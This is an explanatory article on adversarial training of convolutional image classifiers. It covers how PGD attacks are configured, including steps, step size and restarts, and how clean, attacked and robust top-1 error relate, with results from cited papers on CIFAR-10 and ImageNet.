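# Adversarial training of convolutional networks: measuring and comparing top-1 error under PGD attack

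## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and adversarial training

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Many classifiers are convolutional networks, which are neural networks that search every part of a picture for the same small patterns. Classifiers make few mistakes on ordinary photographs but many on photographs that someone has altered, often invisibly, to cause a mistake. Adversarial training, one of the most effective defences, alters each training picture in this way before the network learns from it. Researchers judge the result by counting the network's mistakes on ordinary test pictures and on test pictures altered by an attack. The second count depends on the strength of the attack, so a low count can mean that the network is robust or that the attack is weak.

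### From pixels to class scores

A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. These are whole numbers from 0 to 255, which software usually rescales to between 0 and 1.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses a network small enough to follow by hand. Its input is a 28×28-pixel grey picture of a piece of clothing. The first layer has 32 filters, each a 3×3 grid of weights. Each filter slides across the picture, and at every position the network multiplies the nine pixel values under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products, plus a constant. The sum is large where the picture resembles the filter's pattern. The 32 filters produce 32 maps of 28×28 numbers. The network then applies an activation function, a fixed nonlinear function of a single number, to each of these 25,088 numbers. Here it is ReLU, which keeps positive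 numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Max pooling then keeps only the largest number in every 2×2 block, which shrinks each map to 14×14.

The second layer repeats the procedure with 64 filters, each spanning all 32 maps, and ReLU and pooling then leave 64 maps of 7×7. The last layer computes ten weighted sums of those 3,136 numbers, called class scores, one for each class of clothing. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's 50,186 weights and constants. Larger networks work the same way but have more layers. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes a network with 138 million parameters that uses 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones to compute 1,000 class scores from a 224×224 colour image.

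### Top-1 error and the two benchmarks

Top-1 error, the measure used in work on adversarial robustness, is the percentage of test images for which the highest-scoring class is not the correct one. Simonyan and Zisserman report it alongside top-5 error, which counts an image as wrong only when the correct class is not among the five highest-scoring classes. The ImageNet competition ranked its entrants by top-5 error, which is sensible when a photograph shows several objects but has only one label.

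Most of that work uses CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. In this literature, "ImageNet" nearly always means the subset used in the annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that the organisers collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines and gave each photograph one of 1,000 labels. The 2012 edition has 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers withheld the test labels, so papers usually measure error on the validation images. One more misclassified image raises the error by 0.01 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.002 on ImageNet.

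Most robustness papers report top-1 accuracy, which is 100% minus top-1 error. Durgule credits Aleksander Madry and colleagues with popularising the term "robust accuracy" for accuracy under a fixed attack, and it is now standard to report it next to clean accuracy, which is measured on unaltered images. Robust accuracy measures the share of images still classified correctly under attack, which a defence tries to raise, and that may be why papers continue to report it. All results below are converted to top-1 error. The conversion reverses the sign of a difference in percentage points but keeps its size. Relative changes do differ: a rise in accuracy from 30% to 40% is an increase of a third, while the equivalent fall in error from 70% to 60% is a reduction of a seventh.

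### Adversarial examples and the limit on each pixel

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For images that a network classified correctly, they used numerical optimisation to look for the smallest change that would make the network assign a wrong class of their choosing. They found such a change for every image on every network they tested. In one set of photographs, AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, classified every altered picture as an ostrich. The average distortion was 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, less than two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image.

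The direction of a change to an image matters much more than its size. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, the error was 49%. Changes about a sixteenth as large, which an optimiser chose for the particular network, raised the error to 100%.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear to be vulnerable to adversarial examples. If a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs and the average size of a weight is $m$, then shifting every input by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, moves the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs and a 224×224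 colour image has 150,528, so with weights of the same average size, an attacker could use half the ε on the larger image and still move the sum about 24 times as far. As evidence, they built the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack based on the linear assumption, which produced an error of 89.4% on a network trained on handwritten digits. This result shows that near-linear behaviour is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not whether other causes contribute.

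To compare defences, researchers need to agree on what the attacker knows and what the attacker may do, and together these make up the threat model. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, use the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows everything about the network, weights included. The attacker may add to the image $x$ any change δ whose largest entry is at most ε:

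$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The attack succeeds if the highest score for $x+\delta$ no longer belongs to the correct class $y$. The limit ε is the perturbation budget. The usual budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, which some papers write as 8 and 4.

If a pixel's red value is 120, an attacker on CIFAR-10 may set it anywhere from 112 to 128, and an attacker on ImageNet anywhere from 116 to 124. These maximum changes of 8 and 4 are about 3.1% and 1.6% of the full range. The attacker may change every value in the picture, raising some and lowering others, but cannot paint over an object or paste in a new one. A person still sees the same object, perhaps with a faint grain in the smooth areas.

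Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, so a sensible classifier should not react to smaller changes. That argument does not cover the benchmark budgets, which are 4/255 and 8/255. Croce and colleagues instead justify them on the ground that the true label should stay the same for every image within the budget. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detection programs spot the attacked images almost perfectly. This objection matters for whether such attacks would succeed in practice against a system with a detector, but it matters less for comparing two classifiers, since both face the same limit. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes of this kind necessary but not sufficient.

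Robust error is the top-1 error when each image undergoes the worst change the budget allows. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, so researchers instead report the error under a particular attack. That error is at most the robust error, because the attack may miss changes that would cause a misclassification.

### Training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the learning procedure. Write θ for the network's weights, $D$ for the distribution of labelled images and $L$ for the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The objective is

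$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation holds the weights fixed and searches for the change δ that raises the loss most, which gives the attacked image. The outer minimisation then holds the attacked image fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on it. Training alternates between the two steps on every batch and makes new attacked images each time, because a change that worked against the old weights may not work against the new ones. Both steps use the loss instead of top-1 error because the error on a single image is either 0 or 1, so it has no useful gradient.

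Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training this form in 2017. They solved the inner problem approximately with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one. According to Durgule, the argument for PGD was that runs from many random starting points reached similarly high losses, which suggested that it was close to the strongest possible attack that uses only gradients.

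Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training set, and Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal blend of the ordinary loss and the loss on images from their one-step attack. On handwritten digits, with ε at 0.25 of the pixel range, the blend cut the error under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks they trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size still had errors of 86.2% and 90.4%, so the gain came from choosing the changes adversarially. However, the 17.9% is the error against the same one-step attack that supplied the training images, and a stronger attack might have found more mistakes. Blended losses are still used; Durgule's networks, for example, train on half clean loss and half PGD loss.

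Each step of the inner attack requires an extra forward and backward pass through the network, so training with a many-step attack takes a lot of computation. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) put the computation for single-step adversarial training at about 1.5 times that of ordinary training.

### Activation functions

Without activation functions, a stack of layers that compute weighted sums would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. ReLU has long been the default. The table lists ReLU and the usual alternatives, where σ is the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution.

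| Function | Formula | First derivative | Continuous first derivative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(x,0)$ | 0 for $x<0$, 1 for $x>0$ | No, it jumps at 0 |
| Softplus | $\log(1+e^{x})$ | $\sigma(x)$ | Yes |
| Parametric Softplus | $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1+e^{\alpha x})$ | $\sigma(\alpha x)$ | Yes |
| SiLU | $x\,\sigma(x)$ | $\sigma(x)+x\,\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$ | Yes |
| GELU | $x\,\Phi(x)$ | $\Phi(x)+x\,\varphi(x)$ | Yes |
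| ELU | $x$ for $x\ge 0$, $\alpha(e^{x}-1)$ for $x<0$ | 1 for $x>0$, $\alpha e^{x}$ for $x<0$ | Only if $\alpha=1$ |

Xie and colleagues call an activation function smooth if its first derivative is continuous everywhere. ELU with α = 2 is not smooth by this definition, since its slope drops from 2 to 1 as the input passes zero. Parametric Softplus approaches ReLU as α grows, and Xie and colleagues set α to 10. For large positive inputs, all six functions have a slope close to 1, so they differ mostly around zero and below it. At an input of −1, the outputs are 0 for ReLU, 0.31 for Softplus, −0.16 for GELU, −0.27 for SiLU and −0.63 for ELU with α = 1.

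SiLU is also called Swish. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, gave that name to $x\,\sigma(\beta x)$, the best function they found in an automatic search over combinations of simple functions. SiLU is the case where β is fixed at 1. GELU is similar, and Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, approximate it as $x\,\sigma(1.702x)$.

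*Three Decades of Activations* (2024) catalogues 400 activation functions. Alternatives to ReLU appeal to researchers because replacing it can take one line of code and leaves the number of filters, layers and weights unchanged. Versions with a trainable parameter add very little, since one β per channel would add 96 parameters to Durgule's small network, or 0.2%. When two networks differ only in their activation function and one makes fewer mistakes, researchers may be tempted to credit the function alone.

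Results on clean images already give reason for caution about SiLU. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that SiLU did worse than GELU. Ramachandran and colleagues compared the two on nine models, and Swish did better on eight and equally well on the ninth. Each team's results favored the function it had proposed. The size of the gain also depends on the architecture. On CIFAR-10, Ramachandran and colleagues found that replacing ReLU with SiLU lowered the median clean error over five runs by 0.9 percentage points in one network, by 0.2 in another and not at all in a third.

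Other parts of the training recipe sometimes change along with the activation function. Ramachandran and colleagues advise a slightly lower learning rate for Swish than for ReLU. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured errors of 20.74% for GELU and 21.77% for ReLU, a gap of 1.03 percentage points. The same ReLU network had an error of 22.89% before they changed its layer order and training schedule, so those changes reduced its error by 1.12 points, slightly more than switching to GELU did.

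The attacker's gradients pass through the derivative of the activation function, so changing the activation function changes the attack as well as the network. Xie and colleagues showed the effect on ImageNet with two trained ReLU networks whose weights they kept fixed. They ran a one-step attack on each, first with ReLU's own derivative and then with the derivative of Parametric Softplus in its place. The error under attack rose from 83.1% to 87.1% on the network with ordinary training, and from 51.3% to 52.0% on the one with adversarial training. When networks differ in activation function, an error table alone therefore doesn't show how much of the difference in error comes from the network and how much from the attack.

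## The PGD attack and its number of steps

Researchers most often use PGD to measure error under attack, and they usually name it by its number of steps K, as in PGD-10 or PGD-50. This name leaves out the step size, the number of restarts and the rule for counting successes, any of which can change the measured error.

### One update

The attack that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built into training also serves as a test. The attacker first adds to every pixel value of the image $x$ a random number between −ε and ε. This gives the starting image $x^0$. The attacker then applies the following update K times:

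$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)\Big)$$

Reading from the inside out, the update works like this:

1. The attacker runs $x^t$ through the network, computes the loss for the correct class $y$, and works back through the layers to find the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value.
2. The sign function turns each positive slope into +1 and each negative slope into −1.
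3. Each pixel value moves by the step size α in the direction of its sign, which raises the loss.
4. The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ takes any value that is now more than ε from the original and returns it to the nearest allowed value.
5. Clipping keeps every value in the valid pixel range. If a pixel value was 253 and ε is 4, the projection would allow 257, and clipping cuts this to 255.

The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

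Taking the sign removes the size of the slope, so a pixel value with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a steep slope. This suits a budget that limits each value separately, as with the fast gradient sign method, because on a linear function the strongest allowed attack moves every value to the limit of its allowed change.

In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how much PGD depends on using the sign of the gradient. They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255, tuning the step size for each version of the attack. After seven steps of ordinary PGD, 86.9% of the pixel values were at the edge of their range and the error was 56.81%. With the raw gradient instead of its sign, these figures were 59.1% and 55.46%. A third version also used raw gradients, but kept a running total of the changes and applied the limit only to the copy of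 the image that goes into the network. Its error was 57.12%, slightly higher than with ordinary PGD, so the sign is not essential.

Their step-by-step record also shows that most of the rise in error comes in the first few steps. The error under ordinary PGD was 34.49% after one step, 47.20% after two and 53.26% after three. The seventh step added only 0.24 percentage points.

### How far K steps can move a pixel

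Suppose ε is 4 and α is 1, in units of 1/255, so a pixel's offset from its original value must stay between −4 and 4. If the random start puts the offset at −3 and the loss rises steadily as the offset increases, the gradient's sign is always +1. The offset then takes seven steps to reach 4, where the loss is highest. An eighth step would take it to 5, and the projection would return it to 4. A five-step attack would stop at 2, before reaching the highest loss.

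In general, K steps move a pixel value by at most Kα. A value that starts at $s$ has to travel ε − $s$ to reach the right-hand edge, and since $s$ can be as low as −ε, the longest possible journey is 2ε. An attack can therefore take every value to either edge only if

$$K\alpha \ge 2\varepsilon$$

If Kα is less than 2ε, only a fraction Kα/(2ε) of the randomly placed values can reach the edge they move toward.

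Kα should be comfortably larger than 2ε, because the gradient at one point doesn't reliably show which value in a pixel's allowed range maximizes the loss. That pixel's gradient can change sign as the other pixels change, and each step in the wrong direction takes a second step to undo.

*MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025), a method that trains on new attacked images and on those from the previous pass through the data, generates its CIFAR-10 training images with 10 steps of 2/255 and ε = 8/255. Kα is 20/255 and 2ε is 16/255. A pixel value that starts at the wrong edge of the allowed range needs eight of the ten steps to cross it, leaving only two, enough for one step in the wrong direction and one to reverse it. With the same step size, a 30-step attack would have 22 steps to spare and a 50-step attack 42.

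### What 10, 30 and 50 steps test

At a step size of ε/4, ten steps are close to the minimum. A 10-step test therefore mostly shows whether a network withstands an attack with about as many steps as the one it trained on. Running 30 steps tests whether the 10-step attack stopped while the loss was still rising, and running 50 steps tests the same for the 30-step attack. If the error rises from 10 to 30 steps, the 10-step figure was too low. If it stays level from 10 to 50, more steps would probably not raise it with the same starting point, step size and loss.

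These three numbers have no special status, and researchers choose their own. Xie and colleagues, whose work on smooth activation functions appeared in the previous section, tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 (a 50-layer convolutional network) with SiLU activations at four step counts between 5 and 200. Mahdi and colleagues tested the smaller ResNet-18 at four step counts between 40 and 1,000.

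| Steps | ResNet-50 with SiLU, ImageNet, ε = 4/255: error (%) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255: error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51.3 | – |
| 10 | 56.3 | – |
| 40 | – | 47.77 |
| 50 | 57.3 | – |
| 200 | 57.7 | 47.87 |
| 500 | – | 47.90 |
| 1,000 | – | 47.90 |

On the ResNet-50, going from 5 to 10 steps added 5.0 points, going to 50 added another 1.0, and going to 200 added 0.4. Xie and colleagues give a step size of 1/255 for the 200-step attack. If the shorter runs used the same step size, the 5-step attack could have moved each pixel value by at most 5/255. That is too little to cross a range 8/255 wide, and only five-eighths of the pixel values could have reached the edge they were moving toward. This would explain at least part of the increase between 5 and 10 steps.

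Xie and colleagues consider the attack converged at 200 steps, although the last fourfold increase in steps still found about 200 more mistakes among the 50,000 validation images, so error was still rising slightly. The number of steps hardly matters when two networks differ by five points, but it matters a lot when they differ by half a point or when one paper reports 10 steps and another 200, because going from 10 to 200 steps changes this network's error by 1.4 points.

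The ResNet-18 curve is much flatter. The error rose by 0.13 percentage points between 40 and 1,000 steps, or 13 of the 10,000 test images, with no increase over the last 500 steps.

Even so, a flat curve does not prove that the attack has found every mistake the perturbation budget allows. All the runs in a sweep use the same loss and gradients, so a problem with either usually affects the attack at every number of steps. The extreme case is gradient masking, in which the gradients are useless to the attacker although adversarial examples still exist.

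PGD can miss adversarial examples even on a network with no sign of this fault. Mahdi and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 in the table for 50 epochs (passes through the training images) and a second version with the same method for 70. On the second version, PGD with 40 steps and five restarts gave an error of 47.03%, while AutoAttack, a fixed set of four different attacks, gave 50.21%. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for about 320 test images, roughly 25 times as many as the extra 960 steps found on the first version.

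### Step size

More steps cannot make up for a badly chosen step size. Suppose the single pixel value in the earlier example again starts at −3 with α = 1, but the loss now peaks at 2.5. The value climbs to 2, steps over the peak to 3, and then alternates between the two, so it is no closer to the peak after 100 steps than after six. With α = 0.4, it takes 14 steps to come within 0.1 of the peak, and then alternates between 2.2 and 2.6. A small step is more precise but slower, and it may leave the value on a minor peak close to where it started.

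At the other extreme, a step of 2ε takes a pixel value from anywhere in its allowed range to an edge in one move. From then on, every value with a nonzero gradient sits at one edge or the other, so the attack tries many combinations of edge values but nothing in between.

Croce and Hein (2020) compared PGD step sizes on 43 networks from published defences in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack. They ran PGD for 100 steps with five restarts and changed only the step size. The table gives the error for three of the CIFAR-10 networks, all at ε = 8/255. One is by Mądry and colleagues, one by Shafahi and colleagues, who had proposed a form of adversarial training that needs less computation, and one by Zhang and Wang. The last column is for Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein's version of PGD, which adjusts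 its step size during the attack.

| Network | α = ε/10 | α = ε/4 | α = 2ε | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 55.07 | 55.17 | 53.54 | 55.44 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | 55.55 | 54.40 | 51.17 | 56.70 |
| Zhang and Wang | 32.62 | 33.21 | 42.69 | 37.97 |

The error of the Shafahi network ranges from 51.17% to 55.55%, a spread of 4.4 points, and a paper could truthfully label every one of those runs "PGD-100". The choice of step size also changes how the Shafahi and Mądry networks rank. The Shafahi network's error is lower than the Mądry network's by 2.4 points at a step size of 2ε and by 0.8 at ε/4, but higher by 0.5 at ε/10 and by 1.3 under Auto-PGD. Since every measured error is a lower bound on the robust error, the highest figure for each network is the most informative, and by that standard the Mądry network is better.

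On the Zhang and Wang network, by contrast, the measured error is about ten points higher with the largest step than with the smaller ones. Croce and Hein found the same pattern on several other defences. They suspect that these defences distort the loss so much that following the gradient closely no longer helps. With a step as large as 2ε, they say, PGD works more like an informed random search, which does better on such networks.

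"Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks" concludes that no fixed step size is best for every network. Its attack, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε and decides at set checkpoints whether to halve it. In a 100-step run, the checkpoints fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if it did not halve the step at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, the attack resumes from the best point it has found. Auto-PGD also adds momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next.

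With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD found more mistakes on 32 of the 43 networks than the best of six fixed-step versions, which used the three step sizes, each with and without momentum. On most of the other networks, a step of 2ε did best.

A researcher who prefers ordinary PGD can get some of the same benefit by trying several step sizes on every network in a comparison, because a single step size may suit one network's loss better than another's. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, explains that an attack's default settings come from tests on earlier defences, so they may work badly or fail on a new one.

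### Restarts and counting the worst case for each image

A restart runs the whole attack again from a new random starting point. Mądry and colleagues argued for PGD by showing that 100,000 restarts on each of a few test images reached similar losses. The end points were about as far apart as random points, so the loss seems to have many separate peaks of similar height. Mądry and colleagues accepted that a few isolated higher peaks might exist.

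Similar losses do not have to mean identical predictions. One peak may lie just across the boundary between two classes and another just short of it, so a restart can still turn up a new mistake. On the ResNet-18 from the step sweep, Mahdi and colleagues measured the effect of adding restarts to a 40-step attack:

| Restarts | Total steps per image | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 47.77 |
| 5 | 200 | 48.06 |
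| 10 | 400 | 48.14 |
| 20 | 800 | 48.18 |

Five runs of 40 steps found 29 more mistakes than one run of 40 steps. A single run of 200 steps, which takes the same amount of computation, found only 10 more. At least on this network, once the attack has enough steps to converge, adding new starting points is more effective than adding steps. Both gains are small, and they shrink as more runs or steps are added.

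PGD with a very large number of restarts can sometimes be as effective as more varied attacks. Qin and colleagues measured an error of 47.19% on their own network, using a variant of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts. Croce and Hein tested the same defence with AutoAttack, which takes much less computation, and found an error of 47.16%.

Robust error depends on whether any allowed change to an image causes a mistake. An image should therefore count as an error if the network misclassifies any altered copy of it, from any step, restart or attack in the test.

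The per-image rule makes a difference even with only two runs. Suppose each run succeeds on 40 images out of 100, with 35 of them in common. Each run gives an error of 40%, and so does their average, but the per-image rule gives 45% because it counts every image on which at least one run succeeds.

Without the rule, an attack with more steps can give a lower error. One reason is that a step of fixed size may move a pixel value past the region where the network makes a mistake. Another is that PGD raises the loss, and the loss can rise even as a wrong prediction becomes correct. Suppose that after 10 steps a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.45, a second class 0.50 and a third 0.05. The network is wrong, and the loss is −log 0.45, or 0.80. Ten steps later the probabilities are 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32. The loss has risen to 1.02, but the correct class has the highest probability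 again.

If enough images behave like this, a test that checks only the final image will show the error falling as K grows. Durgule describes this kind of test as standard practice. Keeping the restart with the highest loss for each image does not solve the problem, since in the example above it would keep the harmless version.

Under the per-image rule, if the starting points and step size stay fixed, the error cannot fall as K increases. If a published sweep shows the error falling with more steps, at least one of these conditions was not met. A small drop may come only from new random starting points, but a large one suggests that the test did not count some attacks that had succeeded at earlier steps.

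### Following the attack step by step

If we record the step at which the network first misclassifies each image, one K-step attack can give the error for every step count up to K, with no need for separate runs. The error at k steps is the share of images misclassified by step k.

In August 2026 Durgule published a study of such records. It compared three copies of the small network, one trained normally and two trained adversarially with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 of the pixel range (about 26/255 and 51/255). These budgets are far larger than the usual ones on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The test attack used 20 steps of ε/4, so Kα was 5ε, and it took the worst of three restarts for each of the 10,000 test images.

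| Training budget | Clean error (%) | Error under attack, ε = 0.1 (%) | Error under attack, ε = 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 8.39 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 0.1 | 13.98 | 27.02 | 91.65 |
| 0.2 | 15.57 | 24.74 | 31.76 |

The network trained at a perturbation budget of 0.1 had an error of 27.02% at that budget and 91.65% at twice that budget. Training on larger perturbations prevented this sharp rise and increased clean error by only 1.6 percentage points.

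To record the attack step by step, Durgule ran it once with ε = 0.1 on each of 3,000 test images per network that the network had classified correctly beforehand. The network with ordinary training mostly failed at the first step. The failures of the network trained at 0.1 were scattered over the 20 steps, and many images survived the whole attack on the network trained at 0.2. The two adversarially trained networks had similar final average losses, 0.388 and 0.440, although their errors differed by almost 60 points. Durgule concludes that the step of first failure reflects robustness and that average loss does not.

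That comparison takes its loss figures from a budget of ε = 0.1 and its 60-point gap from ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the errors of the two networks are 27.02% and 24.74%, so we should expect similar losses. The steps to failure cannot differ very much at this budget either, because the errors in the table imply that about 85% of the correctly classified images survive the attack on one network and 89% on the other. To show that average loss is misleading, the study would need loss curves at ε = 0.2. The step of first failure still has an advantage, because it counts mistakes directly, whereas a few images with a very high loss can raise the average without adding any mistakes.

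Durgule also measured the cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps, which bears on how many steps an attack needs. At the start of the attack, the similarity averaged 0.758 on the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 on the network trained at 0.2, where 1 means identical directions. Low similarity probably means that more pixel values reverse direction early on, which would use up more of the steps beyond the minimum of 2ε/α. Durgule reports that the loss levelled off before step 20 at both budgets, which suggests that the attack had enough steps. These results come from one small network and one dataset of simple greyscale images, and the study did not check its error rates with AutoAttack.

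### Reading PGD labels

Papers shorten the description of an attack in different ways, and similar labels can refer to quite different tests.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| PGD-50 | 50 steps |
| PGD-50-10 | 50 steps, 10 restarts |
| PGD10-2 | can mean 10 steps with ε = 2/255 |
| PGD+ | 40 steps, 5 restarts |
| S3TA-16-30 | a network trained with 30 PGD steps |

The second label comes from *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022), which used it to test single-step training methods. The attack needs 500 forward and backward passes for each image, or five million for the CIFAR-10 test set. In PGD10-2 the second number is a budget, not a number of restarts. A reader who confused the two would mistake a short attack at a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget for one with two restarts at the full budget. Mahdi and colleagues call their 40-step attack PGD+.

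In the network name S3TA-16-30, from *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019), 16 is the number of times the network applies its attention mechanism to an image, and 30 is the number of PGD steps used in training. The paper's test attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps and were targeted, meaning that they pushed each image towards one wrong class chosen at random. This is harder for the attacker than causing any mistake at all, so the error under a targeted attack is not comparable with the error under an untargeted attack of the same length.

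Some CIFAR-10 papers use a perturbation budget of 0.031, about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. The difference is slight, but Croce and Hein list networks tested at the two budgets separately.

Another researcher can repeat a PGD attack only if its description gives the budget, the number of steps, the step size, the number of restarts, the loss, whether the attack is targeted, and how the test combines the results for each image. Mahdi and colleagues give the first four for PGD+: ε = 8/255, 40 steps, a step size of 0.01 and five restarts. These settings are enough to check that the attack can move each pixel far enough, since 40 steps of 0.01 can change a pixel value by 0.4 of the full range, more than six times the 2ε it might have to move.

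## Clean error and error under attack

Under the per-image rule, if the test also counts mistakes on the unaltered image, any measured error under attack lies between the clean error and the robust error.

### Why the three errors have a fixed order

For a test image $x$, let $B(x)$ be the set of all images within the perturbation budget, and let $A(x)$ be the images that a given attack tries, starting with $x$ itself. Each error is the percentage of test images for which the network gives a wrong class to at least one image in a set:

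| Error | Set in which one mistake is enough |
|---|---|
| Clean error | $\{x\}$ |
| Error under attack | $A(x)$ |
| Robust error | $B(x)$ |

The attack tries the unaltered image and stays within the budget, so $\{x\} \subseteq A(x) \subseteq B(x)$. A mistake in a smaller set is also a mistake in any set that contains it, and therefore

$$\text{clean error} \;\le\; \text{error under attack} \;\le\; \text{robust error}$$

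Leaving out the unaltered image can break the left-hand inequality, because altering an image sometimes corrects a network's mistake. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 networks on 19 kinds of altered image, some with geometric masks overlaid. When they estimated the attacks' success from the fall in accuracy alone, these corrections made the estimate 3.09 points too low on average.

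The right-hand inequality means a low error under attack can come from a robust network or from a weak attack. One network on the RobustBench leaderboard, a WideResNet with an extra block based on differential equations, has an error of 28.72% under AutoAttack. Adding attack images made on the network it was built from to the test raises the same network's measured error to 35.80%.

According to *RobustBlack* (2024), finding the exact robust error is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. For a few networks, however, a mathematical proof gives an upper bound. One five-layer network on the leaderboard has a clean error of 55.27% and an AutoAttack error of 67.36%. Its developers proved that no allowed change causes a mistake on 32.24% of the test images, so its robust error is between 67.36% and 67.76%. A much larger network on the same leaderboard has a clean error of only 7.20% but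 an AutoAttack error of 70.65%. Its robust error is at least that high, so the small network is certainly more robust, although it misclassifies more than half of the unmodified images. Most published networks have no useful upper bound, so a stronger attack could still change their ranking.

### Clean error plus boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts:

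$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Boundary error is the percentage of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. Clean error and boundary error add up exactly to the percentage of images for which the network makes a mistake somewhere in $B(x)$, because for each such image the network either gets $x$ wrong, or gets $x$ right and an allowed change moves the image across the boundary. A weak attack can underestimate only the boundary error, because measuring clean error requires no attack.

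Zhang and colleagues show with an artificial example that the two parts of robust error, clean error and boundary error, can conflict. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates between neighbouring strips of width ε. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has a clean error of 0%, but every input is within ε of the other class, so its boundary error and robust error are both 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a clean error of 50% but no boundary error, so its robust error is only 50%.

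Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a score $f(x)$ whose sign is the prediction, and a loss φ that is large for negative arguments, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big) + \max_{x' \in B(x)} \phi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

The first term penalises wrong answers on clean images. The second term grows when an allowed change to the image flips the sign of the score, and it does not use the label. A smaller λ puts more weight on the second term. Most later work writes this weight as β, so a larger β favours robustness.

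In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues trained networks with three values of β on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031 and on Restricted ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet classes, with ε = 0.005. The boundary column below is the difference between the other two.

| Dataset | β | Clean error (%) | Boundary error found (points) | Error under PGD-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
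| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 15.04 | 41.30 | 56.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 14.45 | 38.92 | 53.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 15.54 | 35.88 | 51.42 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1 | 7.73 | 12.37 | 20.10 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 3 | 9.25 | 8.47 | 17.72 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 6 | 11.08 | 6.79 | 17.87 |

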